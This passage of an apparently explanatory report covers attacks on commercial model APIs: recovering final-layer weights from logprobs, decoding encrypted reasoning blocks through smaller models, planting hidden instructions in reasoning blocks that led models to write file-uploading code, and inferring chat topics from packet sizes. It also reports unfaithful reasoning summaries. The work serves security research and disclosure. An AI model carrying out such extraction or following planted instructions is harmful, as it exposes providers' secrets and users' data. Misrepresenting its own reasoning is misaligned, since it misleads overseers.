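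They measured how closely each method reproduced the true logits, in bits of agreement, and how many requests it took.

| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs | Bias four tokens and compare with R | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five logprobs | Bias five tokens and solve for all of them | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| One logprob | Lower one token's score by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
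| No logprobs | Search one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| No logprobs | Search many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| No logprobs | The same, with better-chosen biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The second method should in theory be the quickest, but it magnifies rounding errors and needs repeated requests.

The last method takes 3.7 requests per logit, close to the minimum of three. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and finding a logit to 18 binary places within a range of 100 takes about 25 bits. A provider that withholds logprobs therefore forces an attacker to send a minimum number of requests, but that minimum is low for someone prepared to send many.

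### What the extraction cost

Carlini and colleagues ran the four-token method on five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

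OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, it also let the team compare the recovered layer with the real one, and the typical error was below 0.0007 per entry after fitting G. The team didn't run the full extraction on the other three models because it wanted to keep their weights secure, so their extraction costs are projections from the models' sizes.

Carlini's team admitted that learning this layer had no immediate practical use. The width gives some indication of a model's total size, and the layer might help with other attacks, for instance by showing how a provider's fine-tuning service alters a model. Their stronger claim was that nobody had taken precise information from a deployed transformer before. Earlier attacks that copied a model's exact parameters had worked only on small networks and under generous assumptions.

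### Working with the provider's consent

The team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the dates. The researchers thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they noticed that it would work on the APIs of commercial language models. They built a proof of concept in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several others, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper appeared that month.

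The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting any parameters. This protected them legally and let OpenAI tell them whether the widths they computed from API responses were right. They could not have checked this themselves because the true widths are secret. OpenAI and the researchers could also decide together what to publish. The researchers published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002, which OpenAI had retired by then, and withheld those of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. They deleted all the data from the attack.

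Deleting the data slightly limited the team's later research. They devised a test to determine which of two common rescaling steps a model applies before its final layer. They could run it on the data from ada and babbage but not on GPT-3.5, because they had already deleted the GPT-3.5 logprobs.

The case has limits as an example for other researchers. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so they had easier access to the right people than a graduate student with an API key would have. The consent they obtained covered only the five models in the table. The paper names Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable because its API offered the same kind of settings, but the published results come only from OpenAI's models.

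Others found the leak during the embargo. Justin Chiu released openlogprobs, software that uses a similar method to recover logits from logprobs and logit bias, and a group at the University of Southern California independently worked out the whole attack.

### The parallel discovery

Between 1 and 19 February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000. OpenAI's API sometimes gave different logprobs for identical requests, perhaps because different machines answered them. The researchers therefore left two tokens unbiased in each request and used the gap between those tokens' logprobs to identify which variant had answered.

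The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson's team guessed that the width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted responses can only push the count up. About 500 bad responses would explain the difference. The team added that models of that width typically have around 7 billion parameters, though a model built from several specialised parts could have many more. This evidence is much weaker than what Carlini's team had, since OpenAI did not confirm the number. Still, a plausible estimate for a GPT-3.5 model became public in the same month that Carlini's team withheld its figures.

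Carlini's team treated the leak as a vulnerability to report and repair, while Finlayson's team preferred to call it a feature, because customers could use it to check what a provider was selling them. W confines each model's logits to a distinct space, and that space works as the model's signature. Finlayson's team compared one output from a checkpoint of a small Pythia model with the signatures of several checkpoints and related models, and the output matched only the checkpoint that had produced it. A customer could use a signature to detect an unannounced change of model. If the logits changed but the signature didn't, the provider had probably altered a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. An auditor could also catch a company that was selling somebody else's open model under its own name.

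Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm and that providers didn't need to change their APIs. Their case is fairly strong for the width alone, which doesn't help a rival build a better model. It is weaker for the layer's contents, because nobody had yet tested whether they were useful to an attacker. Either way, a provider could reasonably prefer to choose which facts about its model customers can verify. OpenAI asked for the GPT-3.5 widths to be withheld, which shows that it regarded them as confidential.

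### The defences and their costs

Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, and Anthropic, which had never offered it, was not vulnerable. But customers use the setting. OpenAI explains on a help page how to stop a model from continuing "Once upon a" with "time" by giving a bias of −100 to the two tokens for the word, with and without a leading space. Without logit bias, the company that sorts its email would lose its way of restricting answers to "complaint" and "other". That loss has mattered less since August 2024, when OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which hold an answer to a format the customer defines, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Removal might not be a lasting fix, since Carlini's team warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could also reveal logits through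 a series of requests.

A block-list is a milder version that would let customers ban tokens but not promote them. The "time" example would still work, but the email company would have to ban every token except two. Carlini and colleagues say that a block-list would prevent their attack, but this depends on how it is implemented. If the list could be very long and the logprobs reflected it, a customer could ban the top tokens, read the logprobs of the next ones and work down the vocabulary. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep the list short or calculate the logprobs before applying it.

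A provider can also keep both settings but forbid customers to use them in the same request. Few customers need to, so the rule would inconvenience them little. The method without logprobs would still work, but the extra expense and time would deter a curious student, though not a rival company. The team estimated that this method costs about ten times as much, though its own request counts, 3.7 against 0.25, suggest nearly fifteen times. On the higher figure, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost around $3,000 instead of $200, and an account limited to 10,000 requests a minute would have needed about six weeks instead of three days.

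Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate. The noise has to be the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt, or the customer can average it away. Noise strong enough to hide the layer also makes the logprobs less useful to customers such as the email company, which uses them to pick out doubtful cases. The rounding that providers already do for speed offers no protection. The team ran a LLaMA model at 16, 8 and 4 bits of precision and found the same width with the same number of queries each time.

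A provider could target the attack more precisely by capping the number of biased requests per prompt, because an attacker needs more than h logits for the same prompt to find a model's width h. With five logprobs per request, a cap of 200 would yield at most 1,000 logits, and the attacker could not tell a model of width 2,000 from one of width 8,000. To enforce the cap, the provider would have to store every customer's prompts. It would also have to pool records across accounts, since an attacker could open several, and pooling them creates a privacy risk. The provider could instead use software to detect suspicious patterns of requests, but researchers have often found ways past such detectors.

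The remaining defences change the model. A provider can disguise its width by adding columns to W and feeding them random numbers, with values small enough to leave the answers almost unchanged. Carlini's team made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide. This misleads an attacker about the width, but the logits still depend on the real columns as well as the added ones.

A more thorough change would put a nonlinear step near the end of the network, so that the logits no longer lie in a low-dimensional space. This removes the cause, but the version that Carlini and colleagues describe needs a final matrix with more entries than the square of the vocabulary size. For 100,000 tokens, that is over 10 billion entries, more than in an entire 7-billion-parameter model. Finlayson's team points to other designs that perform well and don't have the bottleneck, but a provider would have to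 train a new model to use one.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI chose a version of the third defence. Since 3 March 2024, a logit bias has affected which token the model writes but not the logprobs that the API returns. Customers can no longer use the bias to add a chosen token to the returned list, which contains only the tokens the model ranks highest for that prompt. Carlini and colleagues confirm that this change stopped their logprob attacks.

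OpenAI had only recently exposed its chat models to this attack. Its changelog dates the addition of logprobs to the Chat Completions API, the interface for those models, to 15 December 2023, the month the researchers sent their notices. Neither of the changelog's two entries for March 2024 mentions the new behaviour of logit bias.

Customers found out about the change when their programs stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had been setting a bias of 100 on certain tokens so that the returned logprobs would cover only those. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another contributor dated the change to about 4 March and noticed that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of 5. A third linked it to the research on recovering a model's final layer. OpenAI had good reason to keep quiet during the embargo,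 but the paper came out within weeks, and OpenAI could have explained the change then. Government agencies that object to silent fixes have in mind cases like this, where the people affected had to work out the reason from somebody else's publication.

The larger number of logprobs partly made up for the loss. The email company could no longer force its two labels to appear in the results, but they would usually be among the 20 candidates anyway. The increase doesn't make the attack possible again by itself, because each new prompt adds h unknown numbers (the hidden state) and returns only 20 known ones. When h is in the thousands, the unknowns always outnumber the equations.

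Google's change is less well documented. According to the blog post, both companies limited customers' ability to supply a logit bias and see logprobs in the same query, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible.

OpenAI's API reference still lists both settings. Its *Create chat completion* page, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example, gives the same range of −100 to 100 for the bias and a maximum of 20 for the logprobs. According to the page, support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so the page alone doesn't show which settings a given model supports.

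In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that some GPT-5 models rejected requests for logprobs with a message that reasoning models don't support them. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned logprobs when the developers turned reasoning off. Requests for two or more alternatives per token produced server errors on several models, but later began to work on GPT-5.4. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but rejected requests for logprobs. These tests were informal, OpenAI has since superseded the models, and the results don't show whether a refusal was a security measure or a missing feature. They suggest that exposure now depends on the model and its settings, and can change without notice. The slower attack remains possible in principle where a model accepts a bias that steers its answers.

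### What twenty logprobs still reveal

Even without using any bias, a customer can learn something about how the provider runs a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to work out which number format a model uses for its logits. Two of the paper's five authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the 2024 attack.

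FP32, a 32-bit number format, stores about seven significant decimal digits. BF16 uses half the memory and stores only two or three. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, while the steps in FP32 are about 0.000002. A model that computes its logits in BF16 therefore produces coarsely rounded scores.

The API returns logprobs, each of which is a logit minus the same constant. If the top three logprobs are −0.511, −1.636 and −2.761, adding 20.511 to each gives 20, 18.875 and 17.75, which all lie on the BF16 grid. Three numbers could fit the grid by coincidence, but finding one constant that works for 20 logprobs is very strong evidence that the model used BF16. If no constant works, the method tries a finer format.

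Zhang and colleagues could distinguish four formats this way. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32, while OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The results also confirm that both companies' APIs still returned logprobs for these models, including ones released after the 2024 changes.

The number format of the logits is a minor secret. It could help a rival guess how a provider saves money, but it doesn't establish how the provider stores the weights. OpenAI's change in 2024 could not have prevented this leak, because the method needs only the logprobs that the API returns on purpose. Rounding the logprobs before sending them would interfere with the method but make them somewhat less accurate.

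Logprobs can also carry information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes small classifiers trained to guess attributes of a model's input that the question had not asked about. With only as many top logits as a standard API exposes, the classifiers were less accurate but still beat chance on many attributes. As few as 100 examples were enough to beat chance, even with only the top 20 logits. Classifiers that beat chance can still be wrong often, and a customer who wrote the whole input learns nothing new from them. The result matters more for a business that puts confidential text before its users' prompts and passes the logprobs on to them.

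Customers also have a reason to want logprobs kept available. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap way to detect when a provider has altered a model. The customer repeatedly requests a single output token, averages the logprobs to reduce random variation, and uses a simple statistical test to check whether the averages have changed. This restores some of the checking that Finlayson's team wanted and needs no logit bias, but it shows only that something has changed and doesn't identify the model. If a provider withdrew logprobs to protect its number format, customers would lose this check.

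## Experiments: recovering encrypted reasoning from API responses

Providers were already sending customers the complete text of hidden reasoning, encrypted so that customers could not read it, whereas a customer has to work out a model's width from logprobs. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green found that an encrypted block from one customer's account also worked in another account, and he described the tests in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. That summer, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed how to read the blocks. The providers had left the weakness open after Green's report, but they changed their APIs within weeks of hearing from Panfilov's team.

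### Why providers send the reasoning back

An AI agent that books a trip may need a dozen requests, because it stops after each search while the customer's program fetches the results. With a stateless API, the program resends the whole conversation each time, so the server doesn't have to store anything between requests. OpenAI's developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends including the model's previous reasoning in each request, because this improves the results and lowers the cost.

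The provider could store the reasoning on its own servers, but some customers use an API on condition that the provider stores nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. For these customers, OpenAI treats the storage setting as off even if a request turns it on.

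Sending the reasoning as plain text would solve the storage problem but give competitors good training material. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt approximate reasoning traces for 10,000 questions from the visible answers and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A small open model trained on these traces scored 76.0% on a maths test, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. Real traces would presumably help more.

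Providers also want to stop customers from passing off invented reasoning as the model's own. Anthropic's blocks originally served this purpose. Its 2025 documentation describes a "signature" field that verifies that Claude produced the text. At that time, Anthropic encrypted reasoning when its safety systems flagged it. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers the Claude models that Amazon hosts, the signature field now contains the full reasoning in encrypted form.

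### What the encryption checks

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which hides a text and also detects changes to it. In simplified notation, the provider computes

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

P is the reasoning and K is the provider's secret key. N is a nonce, a number that the provider should use only once with each key. C is the unreadable text that the customer receives. A is the associated data, such as a version number, which the encryption protects against change but does not hide. T is a tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key.

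When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag. If a customer has altered even one character of C, the tags differ and the server refuses the block. A copied block still has a valid tag because nothing in it has changed. The check shows that the provider made the block, but not whether it belongs in this conversation.

The provider can detect replay by including the context in the associated data, A. Suppose a block's A contains account number 417. If account 902 sends the block, the server computes the tag using 902, gets a different tag and rejects the block without looking anything up. If A contains only the model's name and a version number, the tag is correct whichever account sends the block. Panfilov and colleagues found that block headers could contain a model name, a block type, a version and a key identifier, depending on the provider. No provider had described its scheme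 in detail by July 2026, so the researchers inferred how it worked from how the APIs behaved.

### Green's weekend of tests

Green came across the blocks through an error message while setting up an AI agent, then spent about twenty hours testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs with the help of coding agents. The APIs always returned an error for altered blocks and never for unaltered ones, whether Green sent them later in the same session, in a different session or from a different account. OpenAI's blocks also worked with other OpenAI models, but the Claude models were more restrictive. Green concluded that each provider was probably using one key for all its customers. If so, the same key also protected the reasoning of customers who had asked for zero retention.

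A server might accept a block of encrypted reasoning without the model using it, so Green looked for signs that the contents reached the model. In one test, a GPT-5.5 session reasoned about a US Social Security number. When Green sent that session's block to a new session in another account, the model produced the same number unprompted. Most replays had no visible effect, though, and models that Green had told to keep a secret mostly kept it even after a replay. Green also recovered a secret from the length of the reasoning alone, which better encryption would not prevent.

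Green reported the findings through both companies' bug bounties. OpenAI called the report unreproducible, and by the time Green sent the test scripts it was too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in replays or side channels but might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision reasonable and took the responses as permission to publish. By Green's account, only Anthropic said it saw no security implications, although Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that the providers had acknowledged none.

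Anthropic's answer was defensible on the evidence it had. In the most striking result, a model repeated a number that the same person had supplied, and bounty rules favour demonstrated harm. Green still advised both companies to improve their key management and make blocks unusable in other sessions or accounts, even though nobody could yet say what an attacker would do with them. Those changes would have been somewhat inconvenient for customers. If the companies had made them and also refused older blocks, strangers could not have read the sessions that Panfilov's team decoded in July.

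### A smaller model as the reader

Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and often add filters to detect such requests. Their smaller, cheaper models tend to have weaker protection. Because customers sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, the smaller models could also process encrypted reasoning blocks from the stronger ones. Panfilov and colleagues sent blocks produced by a strong model to a weaker model from the same provider and got it to transcribe the contents. The strong model never received a request to reveal its reasoning, so its safeguards had nothing to detect.

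The team tested which models could use one another's blocks in July 2026.

| Provider | Blocks that worked across models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, could generally use one another's blocks | Only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's blocks |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models could use one another's blocks and those of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini | The three older models could use only their own |
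| Google | Six Gemini models could all use one another's blocks | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not respond to blocks from the older 2.5 series |

The Claude results are broader than Green's from May, perhaps because the team tested more systematically or because Anthropic had changed something in between. The exception for Fable 5 shows that Anthropic could already keep one model's reasoning away from the others.

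The researchers had no original text to compare with their transcriptions, so they compared lengths, using the number of reasoning tokens that the API reports for billing. They gave each model 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, transcribed the reasoning and counted its tokens by sending it back to the same model as ordinary input. In a shorter account on the website of Snyk, a security company that took part, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 between the two counts for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the transcriptions came within 5% of the original length. The transcriptions were about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally see.

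Matching lengths are good evidence that the smaller model copied the reasoning rather than condensing or inventing it. But two texts of the same length can still differ in places, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify every token. The check also covers only programming problems, and the team capped each transcription at 12,000 tokens, so transcriptions of longer traces were incomplete.

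The attack was cheap, with an estimated cost of about $720 to transcribe 10,000 traces using Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model, or seven cents each. Someone who collected encrypted blocks from published sessions wouldn't have to pay for the stronger model. The whole study, including the failed attempts, used about $30,000 of API credit.

Besides reading the blocks, an attacker could use one to plant an instruction. The team had o4-mini reason about an instruction to upload presentation files to an outside server, then placed the resulting block in a GPT-5.6 Sol session. When asked for an unrelated script to edit a slide, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one that also uploaded the file. Nothing in the visible conversation mentioned the instruction. The team also planted an instruction this way in a long research session that Claude Opus 4.7 resumed, and the model uploaded its notes after every change. These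 demonstrations show that the attack can work but don't measure how often it does.

The traces could also contain information that the model left out of its visible answer. Opus 4.8 answered a question about car theft with advice for manufacturers, but its hidden reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

Much of the press coverage concerned a further experiment on whether Chinese companies had trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The team gave Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, the first 1% of a decoded Opus 4.8 trace and let it continue. On 29 of 30 questions, Kimi's visible answer shared more wording with Opus's answer than it had without the fragment. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, showed no comparable effect. The researchers say this cannot establish distillation, and they tested only a small set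 of questions.

### Private data in published sessions

Developers often publish logs of AI agents' work so that others can reproduce it. They can delete passwords from the visible text, but they cannot read the encrypted blocks to check them. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model then labelled whether each decoded block contained private information.

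The team found personal information or credentials in 1,028 blocks (0.3% of the total), which came from 328 sessions (4.9%). The share of sessions is much higher because each session contained 47 blocks on average. The team counted 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, but these totals include benchmark sessions, in which agents handle the details of invented people. Sessions from real users contained 126 credentials (62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys), 130 names and 36 postal addresses.

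Of the 704 private items that the team recovered from the reasoning in genuine users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the session, where anyone could read them, so decoding the blocks added little. The other 64 are the clearest harm, because their owners had no way to find them. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and others may have stayed in the blocks after the user cleaned up the visible text. Asking the agent to clean up a session could make matters worse, because the model sometimes listed in its hidden reasoning the secrets it was about to remove.

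The counts depend on an AI judge, which could have mistaken a placeholder for a real key or missed a real one. The team deleted the secrets after counting them, which was the right way to treat other people's passwords but means nobody can recheck the labels. People who publish their sessions are also not typical of all users. The researchers expect private logs to contain more sensitive material, which is plausible because nobody has prepared them for publication, but they did not measure this.

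### The proposed repair

The researchers propose adding the missing context to each block, along with several other changes.

| Change | What it closes | What it breaks or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bind each block to an account | Reading or planting blocks across accounts | Moving a conversation to another account |
| Chain each block to its session and the block before it | Replaying a single block elsewhere | Forking and compacting, unless the design allows for them |
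| Refuse blocks from other models | Using a smaller model to read a stronger one's reasoning | Switching models in mid-conversation |
| Retire the old keys | Reading blocks that are already public | Resuming old sessions |
| Store reasoning on the server | Collecting blocks from published logs | Zero retention, and some movement between projects |

**Binding encrypted reasoning to an account** is the easiest change and requires no storage. It works as in the example with accounts 417 and 902. However, customers move conversations between accounts for ordinary reasons, and gateways may send one customer's successive requests through different accounts. Poixe, a gateway, explains on an undated help page that encrypted reasoning for OpenAI's models fails when the organisation doesn't match. Poixe therefore strips the reasoning from requests, and warns that the model may become less consistent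 and keep revising its plans. If a gateway uses one account for all its customers, they remain exposed to one another, as they do with a shared prompt cache.

When blocks stop being portable, customers can have trouble moving a conversation between platforms, as an accident in January 2026 showed. For several hours, some blocks from Claude models failed when customers moved a conversation between Anthropic's own API and the versions that Amazon and Google host. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix the platforms. Blocks from that period could still cause errors after the repair.

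**The hash chain** ties a block to its place in a conversation. It uses a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Writing τₙ for the reasoning in block n, the server computes a value for the next block:

aₙ₊₁ = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(τₙ ∥ s₂) ∥ s₁)

The sign ∥ means joining texts, and s₁ and s₂ are salts, extra values mixed in so that the same text doesn't always give the same fingerprint. The paper uses τ for both the reasoning and the result, so this version gives each its own symbol. The server puts aₙ₊₁ in the associated data of block n + 1.

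If a program returns blocks 1, 2 and 3, the server decrypts block 1, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the value in block 2, then checks block 3 against block 2 in the same way. If somebody sends block 3 alone, the server has no block 2 to compute from and refuses it. But Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who sends the entire conversation in order still passes. Published logs often contain entire conversations, so including the account number in the formula protects them more than the chain does.

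The chain must also allow for customers changing their own conversations. When a customer forks a conversation to try two continuations, both copies inherit the chain up to that point. When a program compacts a long conversation by replacing old turns with a summary, it may remove block 2 but keep block 3. The researchers suggest requiring only that the remaining blocks be in the right order. To check that nothing is missing from a surviving stretch, the provider would store the top of a Merkle tree, a structure in which each fingerprint summarises the ones below it. A fingerprint typically takes 32 bytes, far less than the reasoning, but storing it would mean the API was no longer entirely stateless.

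The paper also lists a stricter property, under which the server accepts each block only once. Taken literally, this would break ordinary use, because a program using a stateless API resends earlier blocks with every request. The provider would need to count a legitimate repeat as the same use, which again requires keeping records.

**Switching models** mid-conversation conflicts with keeping one model's reasoning from another, and the chain doesn't resolve this. Its design lets customers start a conversation with an expensive model and continue it with a cheaper one. This gives the cheaper model access to the expensive model's reasoning, which is the arrangement the extraction relied on. If the provider refuses other models' blocks, it has to drop the earlier reasoning whenever the customer switches, and the cheaper model continues from the visible text alone.

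Retiring old keys is the only proposed change that would permanently protect blocks already in public logs. Those blocks contain no account number to check, so the server would have to refuse every block under an old key, including those from customers' paused work. To reduce the disruption, the team proposes a transition period in which the server accepts both old and new blocks and customers can exchange old sessions for new ones. The published blocks would stay exposed during that period unless other checks stopped the replay. Confirming who owned an old session could also be difficult, because a provider that promised zero retention may have kept no record linking it to an account.

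If reasoning is stored on the server, the customer receives only a random identifier. Panfilov and colleagues regard this as a complete defence against replay, but the server would also need to check which account is using an identifier. Otherwise someone could copy an identifier from a published log as easily as an encrypted block. Storage would also conflict with zero retention and make conversations less portable. In the forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complains that OpenAI's API does not release encrypted reasoning for responses it has stored, so the developer could not move a conversation to another project or continue it after 30 days.

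The team also recommends stronger nonces, because all customers share a key and a repeated nonce can weaken the encryption. Green had thought Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were probably a bit too short. If they are random, the chance of a repeat among n blocks is about n²/2⁹⁷, or roughly six in a million after a trillion blocks, so stronger nonces are less urgent than binding the context. The researchers also recommend training smaller models to refuse to transcribe hidden reasoning, because encryption cannot control what a model does with a block it has legitimately received.

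### What the providers changed

The team reported its findings to the model providers and to Microsoft and Hugging Face before publishing. All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the original attacks no longer worked. According to the Snyk account, Panfilov and colleagues found that providers had mostly tightened the checks on blocks, for example by including session details so that a block works only with its original conversation and model.

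Anthropic describes a looser rule on a help page. If a request contains reasoning from an account that isn't linked to the sender's, the API drops that reasoning and continues without an error. The next response may be slower and use more tokens. Accounts in the same parent organisation are linked automatically, so the rule doesn't apply between them. Anthropic says the rule is meant to keep shared or leaked logs from exposing private information, and to make it harder for people who collect reasoning for distillation to move their logs to a new account after a ban.

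Silently dropping blocks spares customers an error in the middle of a task, but outsiders can no longer tell from a successful request whether the model received the reasoning. They have to look for the reasoning's effect on the answer, as Green did.

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations", according to the Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted*. He denied that the researchers had entered Anthropic's infrastructure or recovered encryption keys or personal data from its systems. His denial is compatible with the findings, because the personal data came from logs that users had published and the attack did not require the key. Google and OpenAI did not comment, according to the Italian site Assodigitale.

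According to Thairath Online, Panfilov said that the same technique still exposed some reasoning traces and that a complete fix would require restructuring the APIs. This seems to contradict the paper's statement that the attacks had stopped working. The most likely explanation is that the providers blocked the team's particular methods and stopped customers from reading other people's blocks, but customers could still find ways to expose reasoning from their own sessions. An account check would have that effect. If so, the providers fixed most of the privacy problem but only mitigated distillation.

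Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire their old keys, but don't report that any provider has done so. This matters to everyone whose logs were already public. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, applies the account rule to blocks from four newer models, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but doesn't list the models that the team tested in July. The original method no longer reads the older blocks, but unless providers retire the old keys, the blocks could become readable again if a provider relaxed a check or somebody found a way around it. Copies of public logs are also hard to recall. The Snyk account therefore advises users to treat anything sensitive in a published trace as already exposed, which means replacing any passwords and API keys, and to strip the blocks from any log before sharing it.

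### Defences inside one conversation

Binding a block to its conversation doesn't help if the attacker persuades the original model to copy out its own reasoning in that conversation. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against an attack of this kind, made while the model is still working on a task that uses outside tools. The experiments used 100 questions and open models from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, whose real reasoning is readable. An extraction counted as a success if its length was within 10% of the original and at least 90% of the tokens matched.

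| Defence | Average success | After the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | Not applicable |
| Delete the reasoning after the first tool call | 0% | Not applicable |
| Instruct the model not to reveal its reasoning | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Hide the count of reasoning tokens | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Hide all token counts | 12.0% to 15.0% | No length signal to adapt to |
| Report a false count, wrong by up to 30% | 13.0% to 17.0% | Not tested |

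Deleting the reasoning removes the cause, but it also removes the continuity that providers return the blocks to preserve. Qu and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what a defence could achieve, not as a practical option. Of the practical defences, the instruction worked best on average. After the attacker adapted, it still stopped every extraction attempt on the Qwen and GLM models, but 29% of attempts on DeepSeek succeeded.

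An attacker can use the token count to check whether a copy is complete. Hiding only the reasoning count gave weaker protection, because the attacker could estimate it from the total. Hiding every count would prevent customers from checking their bills. The false counts were tested only against an attacker who believed them. The results may not carry over to the commercial models, which have additional filters, but they suggest that a provider should train and instruct its models as well as repair its blocks.

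### Whether users should be able to read the traces

Panfilov and colleagues ask whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all, and find evidence on both sides. Encryption makes distillation harder and lets a model consider dangerous information without passing it on. It may also help with safety. Providers avoid training a model's reasoning to look acceptable, because the model could then learn to hide its real intentions from the people monitoring it. If customers could see every trace, providers would have more reason to do this kind of training.

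Encryption also creates risks for users. Because they can't inspect a reasoning trace, they can't remove their own data from it or see an instruction that somebody else has planted there. The summaries that some APIs supply are an unreliable substitute. On one competition maths problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described an orderly derivation, but the decoded trace showed that the model began by recognising the problem and stated the answer before trying to solve it. The researchers say they found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they did not measure how common these were.

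Even without encryption, reasoning traces would sometimes be hard to understand. Some of the decoded GPT reasoning was so compressed that it was nearly illegible. The software developer Armin Ronacher regrets that providers hide reasoning, but notes that the traces of open models can be long and confusing, which is a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. A confusing trace could still help a developer investigate an agent's mistake.

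Oversight is a better reason than privacy to open the traces. If providers bind blocks to accounts and retire the old keys, strangers cannot read a published block, and its owner no longer needs to read it to protect their privacy. But those repairs do not help customers who want to know why a model acted as it did. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that many more people could examine it. This would have a drawback for providers, since even approximate traces from a small model improved the open model trained on them.

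Providers could also delete the reasoning after each turn and return nothing, an option some already offer. This protects secrets and leaves nothing to replay, but the model has to reason afresh at the next turn and users still can't see what it did. The researchers also want providers to tell customers when personal information has entered the hidden reasoning, so that developers can remove the blocks before publishing a log. Providers could do this without revealing any of the reasoning.

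## Experiments: inferring a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic

Extracting a model's final layer or decoding its hidden reasoning requires an API account, but an eavesdropper on a network can learn something about another person's conversation with a model just by watching the encrypted packets. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 and 2025, and both times they told the providers before publishing. Several providers responded by padding their packets, which disguises the packets' sizes but leaves other clues.

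The leak comes from streaming. Chatbots and many API customers receive an answer in pieces, because people prefer not to wait for the whole text. The server typically sends each token, or a few at a time, in a separate message. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, adds only a constant to the length of each message in the forms that providers use, so an observer can tell from a packet's size how much text it contains.

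### Turning token lengths back into sentences

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University (2024) turned a list of packet sizes back into text. In their example, "I need more details about your rash.", the token lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word as part of its token. In some services each message repeated all the earlier text, so the team subtracted each message's length from that of the next.

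Many sentences fit the same sequence of token lengths. Even "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun, can be completed in almost 800,000 ways. The team therefore trained two language models to translate token lengths into English, using answers from GPT-4, which often opens with stock phrases. One-character tokens are nearly always punctuation, so they helped the team divide the sequence into sentences. One model predicted the first sentence, and the other predicted each later sentence using the previous prediction as context.

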